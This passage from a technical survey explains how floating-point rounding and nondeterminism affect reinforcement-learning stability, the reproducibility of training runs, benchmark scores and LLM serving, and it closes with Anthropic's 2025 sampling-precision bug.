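A milder clipping error can arise within the trainer alone. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16 before computing r. Near −10, BF16 values are 0.0625 apart. Even if the rounding errors average to zero in the logarithm, they raise r on average, because the exponential function curves upwards. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 multiply r by 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005.

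Tokens from good answers therefore reach the upper limit too early, and tokens from bad answers reach the lower limit too late. This makes it harder for the model to learn good but unlikely tokens, so its answers become less varied. Keeping the model's outputs in FP32 until the trainer has computed r avoids the problem.

### Rounding at different steps

Two programs can both take BF16 inputs and return BF16 outputs but round at different points in the calculation. Ke and colleagues call this a *rounding-location mismatch*. Suppose one operation produces 1.003 and the next subtracts 1. If the program stores the intermediate result in BF16, 1.003 rounds to 1 and the final result is 0. The final result is about 0.003 if the program keeps the intermediate result in FP32.

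The difference in rounding often comes from compilation, which can fuse several operations into one kernel. A fused kernel can keep intermediate results in FP32, while separate kernels write them to memory in BF16. Ke and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with all four combinations of compiled and uncompiled sampler and trainer. Training was stable when both or neither were compiled, and collapsed when only one was. Switching to an uncompiled sampler therefore restored stability with an uncompiled trainer, without making the trainer more precise.

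They identified three parts of the network where fusion changed the rounding. One was RoPE, which encodes each token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. They changed the trainer to keep the same intermediate results in FP32 as the sampler did, and tested this on four Qwen models. All four collapsed with default settings, but matching the rounding in RoPE alone prevented the collapse in each of them.

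However, matching RoPE reduced the average gap by only 22%, 3% and 9% in the three models measured, and keeping more intermediate results in FP32 sometimes increased it. The average gap is therefore a poor guide to whether a run will collapse. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of the network distort the updates more than errors elsewhere, but they have not shown why RoPE matters so much.

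### Whether rounding or optimisation causes the collapse

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch changes as the model trains, rather than being just a fixed numerical error. In their runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, it rose sharply around step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low. Switching to FP16 did not prevent the collapse, contrary to what Qi and colleagues had found. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training moves the weights into regions where the network amplifies rounding errors.

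Their solution is to lower the learning rate before the collapse. When answer length suddenly increases, the scheduler multiplies the current step number by about 1.8 to set an interval. It then halves the learning rate once per interval, down to a tenth of the original rate. In the 4-billion-parameter model, answers lengthened around step 110, and halving the rate every 204 steps kept training stable, including in FP16. Halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from experiments on two models, so it may not apply elsewhere.

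Three months later, Zhong and colleagues added a control that these experiments lacked. They built a sampler called VeXact that uses the same model code as the trainer and batch-invariant kernels, so both programs compute exactly the same probabilities. They also used a basic algorithm that has no clipping and takes only one step on each batch of answers, which rules out phantom clipping and outdated answers as causes.

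Training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with vLLM went well until step 280. The training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, both rewards kept rising, to 0.753 and 0.534. Both runs used the same learning rate and algorithm, so the collapse depended on the numerical mismatch.

GRPO gave similar results on a smaller model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 when r used the sampler's probabilities, and eventually to almost zero when r used the trainer's. In the second case, the usual measure of how far the model had moved stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

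These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. A lower learning rate can prevent a failure that rounding causes, because it limits how far each biased update moves the weights. FP16 reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it, so it may only postpone a collapse in some setups. The evidence fits a feedback loop in which rounding biases the updates and the changed weights then increase the mismatch.

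Li and colleagues separated two effects that people often measure together. With θ as the current weights and θ_old as the sampler's weights, the total difference for a token is

log π_θ − log μ = (log π_θ − log π_θ_old) + (log π_θ_old − log μ)

The first bracket is the *policy lag*, which appears when the trainer has updated its weights but the sampler has not. The second is the numerical difference at identical weights. In the experiments, the numerical difference stayed nearly constant while the policy lag grew a hundredfold.

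This cannot fully explain the growth that Zhang and colleagues saw, because they compared the programs at the same weights. Li and colleagues trained for only 40 steps and avoided runs that had collapsed, so the numerical part might still grow later. Growth is not always harmful. In Hugging Face's successful runs, the average gap reached 9 as the model became very confident, but did no damage because the engineers had kept it out of r.

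### Samplers that run in FP8

Generating answers takes much of the time in reinforcement learning, so developers have a reason to run the sampler in FP8. Doing so widens the numerical gap, to about 0.02 per token in the 0.6-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on arithmetic puzzles. They compared an FP8 sampler with a BF16 sampler that kept its initial weights for the whole run.

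| Correction | Test accuracy, FP8 sampler | Test accuracy, outdated BF16 sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance weighting | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance weighting and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

An up-to-date BF16 sampler gave 46.5%. *Score centering*, which Martin Marek and Max Ryabinin introduced, subtracts the average value of ∇log π under the sampler's probabilities. In the earlier example with two equally good tokens, it removes the false gradients of 0.02 and −0.02. Score centering alone undid the damage from FP8, but outdated weights also required importance weighting. The test set had only 64 problems, so differences of a few points between the better methods mean little.

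### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the mismatch | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Corrects the gradient but leaves the gap | Often an extra forward pass | Adds noise or leaves some bias |
| FP16 in both programs | Makes the gap much smaller | Loss scaling | Did not prevent every collapse |
| Matched rounding in RoPE | Removes a small but harmful part | 1 to 2% more trainer computation | Tested only on Qwen-family models |
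| Identical programs | Removes the gap | Slower sampling and more engineering | Hard to maintain as software changes |
| Lower learning rate | Slows its growth | Slower learning | Timing depends on a rule of thumb |

FP16 is the easiest to try because the main training frameworks already support it, though values in very large models might overflow its range. Matching the rounding takes little computation, but someone has to inspect both programs for each new architecture.

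For mixture-of-experts models, developers can also record which subnetworks the sampler selected and make the trainer reuse them. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) report in *Relax* that this slows their own training system by 1.9% and another system, veRL, by 32%.

Importance weighting can work well if its thresholds are right. Zhong and colleagues found that GRPO stayed close to the VeXact run when they truncated token weights and rejected answers with a large total mismatch. But they needed the VeXact run as a comparison to tell how well this worked.

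Identical programs eliminate the gradient bias. They close the deployment gap only if the finished model also runs on the same code, but a company may prefer a faster engine for serving users.

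## Why repeated training runs end in different models

Two training runs with the same code, data and random seed can produce different models. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, but not the order in which a GPU adds numbers. The resulting differences start in the last bits of a few sums, and training amplifies them.

### How two runs with the same seed separate

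In the backward pass of flash attention, many processors each compute part of the same query gradient. By default, each one adds its part to a total in the GPU's main memory as soon as it finishes. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the variation in attention gradients to the changing order of these additions.

In mixture-of-experts models, the order of sums can also change because processors on different chips write to the same buffer and coordinate their positions in it as they write, as *DeepSeek-V4* describes. Changing the hardware can also change the results, because a library may choose a different kernel for a different GPU. Splitting a matrix across a different number of chips changes the results too, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).

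*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) measured how soon such runs separate. Three runs of a 1-billion-parameter language model started from the same weights, with the same seed, code and settings. After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 weight arrays differed between runs. The distance between two models' weights grew from 0.0000025 of the length of the weight vector after one step to 0.019 after 100 steps. Two runs on the same machine separated about as fast as runs on different machines.

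They also trained two models from the same seed to the end on the same type of GPU. The final weights were 1.32 apart, compared with 1.42 for models trained from different seeds. Two unrelated vectors of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, so sharing a seed made the final weights only slightly more similar.

### How training amplifies a tiny difference

Each step computes the gradient at the current weights, so a small gap between two copies of a network also changes their next updates. If the loss has curvature λ in some direction, gradient descent with learning rate η changes a gap δ in that direction to

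δₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) δₜ

The gap shrinks if λ is between 0 and 2/η. It grows if λ is negative, which means the loss surface curves downwards, or if λ is above 2/η. With ηλ = −0.01, the gap grows by 1% per step and becomes a million times larger in about 1,400 steps.

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found that the standard deviation of an image classifier's test accuracy was 0.02 across runs with a fixed seed, compared with 0.027 across runs with different seeds.

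Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, then isolated how training amplifies a tiny difference. They made training fully deterministic and changed one weight in the first layer to the next FP32 value, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

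The researchers repeated this with 100 networks, changing a different weight each time, and compared the variation with that from other sources:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of training data | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Rounding in NVIDIA's cuDNN library | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
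| All sources together | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

A one-bit change produced almost as much variation as a new set of initial weights. Any change to the weights, however small, is amplified in the same way, which explains why the sources of variation barely differ in their effects and why combining them adds little.

The result also held for a small language model and for a larger image classifier trained on ImageNet. It was weaker on handwritten digits, where networks disagreed on 0.30% of images after a one-bit change and 0.56% with all sources together. Linear models, whose loss surface has no downward curvature, did not amplify the change, and their test predictions stayed the same. Adding a single hidden layer brought the variation back.

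### When a small change leads to a different solution

Two networks can have different weights and still be close to the same solution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a network up to a chosen step, copying it and slightly changing the copy's weights. They then trained both networks on the same batches with deterministic arithmetic, so the change was the only difference between them.

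To compare the final weights θ and θ′, the researchers mixed them in different proportions a and measured the *loss barrier*, the largest value of

L(aθ + (1 − a)θ′) − aL(θ) − (1 − a)L(θ′)

for a between 0 and 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. A high barrier means that the loss rises on the straight path between them.

In a 20-layer image classifier, changing a single weight at initialisation was enough to produce a high barrier. The same change had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, changes had to be about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks as closely as possible did not lower the barriers, so the networks were probably not rearranged versions of each other.

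Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, using larger batches and using a wider, shallower network all made training more stable, but none removed the early sensitivity. The Adam optimizer increased this sensitivity. The distance between the networks did not grow exponentially over training, so the simple formula for δ describes single steps better than whole runs.

Fine-tuning starts from a trained network and is usually much more stable. However, more pretraining did not always make fine-tuning language models more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, the barriers on two of the tasks were highest when they started from the checkpoint with the most pretraining.

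Summers and Dinneen had seen no such sharp early phase. Accuracy varied nearly as much when the randomness began after 50 of 500 passes through the data as when it began at the start. But their randomness continued to the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made one small change. The two groups also measured different things, and networks in the same basin can still disagree on individual examples.

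### Which results change between runs

Average loss usually changes little when a training run is repeated, but predictions for particular texts vary more. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), repeating eight language-model runs with the same seed changed the final loss by at most 0.0029. *Forking* (2026) reports that the losses of two same-seed runs differed by about 10⁻⁵ at step 2. The researchers also tracked the probabilities of possible next words after "walk their dog". In a repeated run, these probabilities followed the same overall trend but differed along the way.

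Chang and colleagues found the same contrast in safety behaviour. After pretraining, they gave each model the same safety training, with the examples in several orders. They tested the models on 3,212 *jailbreak* prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. For each prompt, they measured how often each model complied in 20 attempts. They then correlated these rates between models, correcting for the limited number of attempts.

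| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same seed, GPU type and software, but separate pretraining runs | 0.851 |
| The same seed, but different hardware and software | 0.839 and 0.842 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.814 |

The pretraining runs in the second row differed only in rounding, yet the result is much closer to the one for different seeds than to the one for a shared run. On harmless prompts, models from the same seed were no more alike than models from different seeds.

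The usual measures gave little sign of this. The two repeated runs had losses of 2.649 and 2.652 on held-out text, while the three original runs averaged 2.655. The repeated runs' average scores on ten benchmarks were 58.1% and 57.8%, compared with 57.9% for the original runs.

An automated judge classified each answer as a refusal or as compliant, and it counted far too many as compliant. Human labels for four of the models still showed that models from the same pretraining run were more alike than models from different seeds. The researchers did not check the same-seed comparison against human labels.

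Average scores can also hide variation in individual test results. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), an extra training phase raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points across three seeds, but its effect on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) describes an earlier study in which fairness measures varied by up to 12.6% between runs with the same seed and data.

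Even the average loss can vary greatly between runs if training is close to failing. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs on deliberately corrupted data diverged, although the runs differed only in their seed.

### What exact repetition requires and costs

A run is repeatable bit for bit only if every operation rounds the same way each time. The simplest way to achieve this is to make processors add their results in a fixed order, but then some processors have to wait.

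| Operation | Cost of making it deterministic |
|---|---|
| cuDNN library, as Summers and Dinneen measured it | About 15% slower |
| Backward pass of FlashAttention-3, as Qiang and colleagues measured it | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |

Adding in a fixed order slows attention the most. Most other operations in a transformer already add in a fixed order, or can do so with little loss of speed. Qiang and colleagues changed the order in which processors handle their blocks so that the processors wait less, which made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

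*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) avoids the waiting. It rounds each partial gradient to a common grid set in advance and adds the results as integers, which give the same sum in any order. With a grid spacing of 0.01, for instance, 0.314 and 0.221 become 31 and 22. The real grid is far finer, and the gradients were as accurate as those of FlashAttention-3. The time per training step for a 1-billion-parameter model was within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic attention, and three runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights.

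To repeat a training run exactly, engineers need deterministic kernels, the same software versions, and the same split of the model and data across chips. They should also record the data order itself, because a seed may not reproduce it on other hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that PyTorch's generator gave the same random integers on five types of GPU for lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but that one of the older GPUs gave different integers for longer lists. Using identical hardware avoids such problems, although the paper also reports replicating training across three GPU types by controlling the rounding.

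Outsiders rarely have all of this information. Chang and colleagues could reproduce the initial weights of a public model exactly and confirm its data order, but they had a different type of GPU and could not match every library version.

According to Qiang and colleagues, deterministic training is becoming standard in industry. DeepSeek's engineers use it to investigate loss spikes because it lets them replay a failure exactly and change one thing at a time. However, it does not make training less sensitive. Any change to the method still alters the weights, and the run can end in a different model for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the change.

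### Comparing a safety intervention with a baseline

Suppose a developer trains one model with a safety intervention and one without, and the first complies with jailbreak prompts 6 percentage points less often. If σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ. Without any real effect, it would exceed

1.96 × √2 σ ≈ 2.77σ

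about 5% of the time. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, σ was 3.44 points for models that had the same pretraining data but different seeds. The threshold is therefore 9.5 points, and a difference of 6 could easily be chance.

With n runs of each kind, the threshold falls to 2.77σ/√n. Three runs of each would lower it to 5.5 points, so an average difference of 6 would be reasonable evidence of an effect. Chang and colleagues also ranked pairs of pretraining datasets by how often the resulting models complied. Comparing one model from each dataset gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of six models per dataset.

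The intervention itself makes the runs diverge, so giving both models the same seed does not remove the variation between training runs. Adding test questions reduces the uncertainty about these two models but not the variation between runs, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found to be about twice as large in variance.

If the intervention comes after pretraining, both models can start from the same pretrained weights, which removes part of the variation. Based on Chang and colleagues' figures, σ would fall to about 2 points. But the result might not hold for another pretraining run. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different seeds.

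Fine-tuning alone can also produce considerably different models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed. Every fine-tuned model was still substantially more harmful than the original, so the paper's main conclusion did not depend on the seed.

Repeated runs give a better average and an estimate of σ, but the estimate of σ is poor with only a few runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which used six seeds to study speech models, estimates how many runs are needed but describes these estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude. For one measure of accent bias, the estimate was 94 runs per configuration.

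Estimating how often rare failures happen also takes many runs. The experiments on corrupted data used 20 seeds per setting to estimate how often training diverged. Even if none of 20 runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Repeating training runs on this scale is seldom practical for large models. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Repeating the comparison on smaller models takes less compute, but the effect and the variation may not be the same size in the large model.

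## Benchmark scores that change with batch size, hardware and number format

A finished language model can give different results each time someone tests it, even though its weights no longer change, partly because it usually chooses each token at random according to its probability. Researchers who want repeatable results use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In exact arithmetic, the same prompt would then always get the same answer.

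Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model with greedy decoding. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them continued by saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City".

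### How server load changes an answer

Generating text takes only a forward pass, whose standard kernels add numbers in a fixed order. When the engineers multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got identical bits every time. The unpredictable order in which GPU processors finish, which makes training runs diverge, therefore does not cause the differences here.

The order of addition depends on the batch size. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. In a large batch, each processor can compute complete sums for different requests. In a small batch, many processors would be idle, so the kernel splits each long sum among several of them and then adds the partial totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The same batch always gives the same output, but users can't see or control how many other requests share their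 batch, so the variation looks random to them.

Serving programs also select kernels partly by the number of tokens in the batch, and two kernels can round the same sum differently, as Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent*. Caching can also affect the result, because a program groups the attention sums differently when it processes 150 tokens at once than when it processes 100 and then generates 50 one at a time. In SGLang, a widely used serving program, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark.

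### How two nearly tied tokens swap

Most rounding differences are far too small to change which token comes first. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the probabilities at the point where two BF16 answers to the same question separate:

| Token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
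| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% |
| 've | 0.49% | 0.52% |

A gap of almost six percentage points looks safe, but it can be a single rounding step. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

log(49.75 / 43.91) = 0.125

BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The gaps between the other logits in the first run are also close to multiples of 0.125, which suggests that the program stored them as BF16 numbers in roughly this range. If the logit of "know" drops by 0.125 and the others stay the same, "know" and "have" both get about 46.6%, "need" gets 3.4% and "'m" gets 2.6%. These are almost exactly the probabilities in the second run, where greedy decoding chose "have".

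Each later token depends on the text before it, so the two answers continue from different text. They may still reach the same conclusion, or one may contain a mistake that the other does not.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the general condition for a swap. If z is a logit in one setup and e is its change in another, token v overtakes the leading token u when

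e_v − e_u > z_u − z_v

One study compared BF16 with FP16 in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Of the 59 answers that differed between the formats, 30 diverged at a step where the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16. The median gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001 where answers diverged, compared with 5.9 at matched steps in answers that stayed the same. The rounding error accumulated in earlier layers was about the same in both groups, so the gap was a much better predictor of a swap than the size of the error.

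Rounding is more likely to change longer answers. If the top two candidates for one token in 1,000 were close enough for rounding to swap them between two setups, about 18% of 200-token answers and nearly all 10,000-token answers would diverge.

### One test under twelve setups

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. Using greedy decoding, they ran five tests of mathematics and programming on two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and two ordinary instruction-following models. They ran the tests in BF16, FP16 and FP32 on each of twelve setups, which covered every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

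The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve setups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Same | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
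| Same | MATH500 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Same | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Same | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The paper's widely quoted figure of "up to 9% variation" comes from the 9.15 in the first row. That number is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst setups can be larger. Across the six A100 setups, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems (36.7% to 53.3%) in BF16, and 13 every time in FP32.

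Answer length also varied. For the same model on AIME'24, the standard deviation for a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens in BF16, 6,000 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in BF16 it averaged only 211 tokens, but the researchers capped ordinary models' answers at 2,048 tokens and reasoning models' at 32,768. Variation of thousands of tokens could hide the effect of methods meant to shorten reasoning.

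FP32 made swaps rare but did not eliminate them. On MATH500, 99.6% of the first model's answers differed across the twelve BF16 setups, and the first difference came at token 65 on average. In FP32, 5.8% differed, and the first difference came at token 1,826 on average. On the hardest programming problems, 24% of the first model's answers still differed in FP32.

It is hard to say which part of the setup matters most. Token probabilities tended to vary more with smaller batches and on A100 GPUs. Using four GPUs instead of two increased the variation on L40S GPUs, but often not on A100s. These patterns did not appear clearly in accuracy, because many word changes, such as "the" to "that", don't affect the final answer.

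### Small tests and hard questions

On a 30-question test, one answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. A swap that turns a single correct answer into a wrong one therefore moves the score by more than many of the improvements that papers report. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each question, its score would have a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 9.1 points

That is roughly equal to the variation in the first row of the table. For this model, changing the GPU or the batch size affected the score about as much as drawing a new random set of answers.

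AIME'24 scores vary more than MATH500 scores partly because AIME'24 has fewer questions. If answers changed independently, going from 500 questions to 30 would multiply the standard deviation by about four, but for the first model it rose almost ninefold. Difficulty probably explains much of the rest. Different lines of reasoning tend to reach the same correct answer on an easy problem, but may lead to different answers on a problem the model solves only sometimes. Hard problems also need longer answers, which give more chances for a token to be swapped.

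Yuan and colleagues conclude that precision has a larger effect on more complex problems, citing larger swings on the medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, than on the easy part. The standard deviations only partly support this. For the first model in BF16, they were 1.67 points on the easy problems, 2.28 on the medium ones and 1.19 on the hard ones. But the variation on hard problems was large relative to the score. In the A100 setups, the model solved between 7 and 9 of the 123 hard problems, so its best score was almost 30% above its worst.

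### Different answers in BF16 and FP16

The same weights can also run in BF16 on one server and FP16 on another, depending on a library's default settings. Du and colleagues kept the GPU, prompts and batch size fixed and changed only the format. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical answers, but 49 to 100% of the answers differed between formats, across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters.

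Much of this disagreement has no effect on the score. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the same program in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, but the two programs both passed or both failed on 97.6%. On GSM8K, the same model scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, although 19 of the 100 answers changed between right and wrong, with nine right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. A Llama model of similar size scored 66%, and only 2% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

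The researchers then tried to make the formats agree with little extra computation. Their method checks the gap between the top two logits at each step. If the gap is below 0.001, the program uses FP32 to recompute the output layer, which turns the last hidden values into logits. This happened at about 1% of steps. The table shows how often TinyLlama gave exactly the same answer in both formats.

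| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP (programming) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 36% | 30% | none |
| FP32 output layer when the top two are nearly tied | 63% | 61% | 55% | under 4% more time |
| FP32 output layer at every step | 60% | 56% | 54% | about 2.5 times as long |
| All arithmetic in FP32, weights still in BF16 or FP16 | 88% | 88% | 89% | about twice the memory |

Recomputing every step takes more compute and works slightly worse, because it also changes logits at steps where the two formats already agreed. Even using FP32 arithmetic throughout did not reach 100%, presumably because the weights had already been rounded to different values in the two formats.

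The low-overhead method helps only in limited conditions. It can't help when the two runs have diverged so much that the top token has a clear lead in each, as happened on 29 of the 100 GSM8K questions. The gain was 36 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but zero for some Qwen models, and it disappeared at a batch size of 8. Most servers use larger batches, so the method suits single-user testing better than a busy service.

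### When averages hold

A model's individual answers can differ greatly between number formats even when neither format is better. Qi and colleagues, who recommended FP16 for reinforcement learning, also tested whether the format changes a finished model's scores. They sampled 32 answers to each question from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with limits of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

| Test | Token limit | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
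|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 8,000 | 22.60 | 20.10 | 22.30 |
| AIME24 | 32,000 | 29.90 | 30.94 | 28.44 |
| AMC23 | 8,000 | 50.38 | 50.60 | 51.54 |
| AMC23 | 32,000 | 62.35 | 63.10 | 62.42 |

No format consistently scored highest. FP16 had the lowest AIME24 score at 8,000 tokens and the highest at 32,000, while FP32 had the lowest at 32,000. Qi and colleagues concluded that higher precision alone does not necessarily improve performance. Each AIME24 score is an average over 960 answers, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of up to about 2.1 points from chance alone. The largest gap in the table, 2.5 points, could therefore be due to chance.

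Yuan and colleagues' sampled results fit this. With 64 answers per AIME'24 problem, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 54.9% in BF16, 54.5% in FP16 and 54.4% in FP32 across six setups. The same model's greedy score in FP32 was 43.3%, so a perfectly repeatable score can still be a poor guide to how well a model usually does. (Greedy decoding may also suit this model less well than sampling.)

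### Remedies and their costs

Thinking Machines Lab solves this by making every kernel batch-invariant, so that the additions for a request always happen in the same order. For matrix multiplication, the engineers used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20%. Attention was harder, because kernels often divide a long text evenly among the available processors. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four processors, each would handle 250, but a different batch could change that division. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, for example three of 256 tokens and one of 232, however many processors are free.

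With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after the engineers improved its attention kernel.

Both SGLang and vLLM now offer a deterministic mode based on this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) put SGLang's slowdown at 34%, compared with the original 62%. The slowdown can be much larger on large multi-GPU systems. Xin and colleagues found that each token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as usual with SGLang's mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long with vLLM's, depending on the load. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for deterministic output slows down every other request in its batch, and total throughput fell by 56% in one test.

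Newer designs try to avoid this slowdown. Detent relies on the fact that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change because the software chooses between them according to the batch. It fixes those choices before the server starts, based on the expected traffic, and takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels and runs selected requests in a batch of fixed shape, which makes them deterministic without slowing other requests.

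Even with batch invariance, results can differ between kinds of GPU and change after a software update. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, reduces variation from a wider range of sources. It stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. Running entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than that, but it is probably not much faster, because all its arithmetic still runs in FP32.

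Across the six A100 setups, LayerCast gave the same AIME'24 score every time. On the easy programming problems, its scores ranged from 73.1% to 74.2%, compared with 69.8% to 74.2% in BF16. A few tokens with nearly equal probabilities can still swap ranks, because FP32 also rounds.

Averaging over several sampled answers per problem leaves the individual answers as variable as before but reduces their effect on the score. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation across six setups was 1.7 points with 16 sampled answers per problem and 0.4 with 64. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging for anyone with enough compute, and FP32 for tests that rely on a single greedy run.

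| Remedy | Variation it removes | Variation that remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Server load and batch size | GPU type, software version, number format | 4% more time to ten times as long |
| LayerCast | Most of the effect of batch size, GPU count and GPU type | Occasional swaps | FP32 arithmetic and more memory than BF16 |
| FP32 output layer at near-ties | Over a third of BF16–FP16 disagreements in TinyLlama | Larger differences, and any at batch sizes of 8 or more | Under 4% more time |
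| Averaging over samples | Most of the chance variation in the average score | Individual answers and consistent differences between setups | One full run per extra sample |

### A precision bug in Claude's servers

Mixing formats can also cause much larger errors than a swap between near-ties. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the output, and the third involved precision.

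The precision bug affected the step that chooses the next token on Google's TPU chips. Claude's sampler keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 99%, and draws one at random. The model computed the probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some later operations to FP32 because the chips handle it natively. Different operations could then produce different results for which token was the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes left out of the selection.

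In a simplified example, the highest probability is 0.501 in FP32 and rounds to 0.5 in BF16. A step that looks for tokens with a probability of at least 0.501 would then find none in the BF16 list.

In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for tokens that went missing under greedy decoding. Its engineers rewrote the sampling code in August 2025 and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second problem, in addition to the mixed precision: a fast, approximate routine for finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

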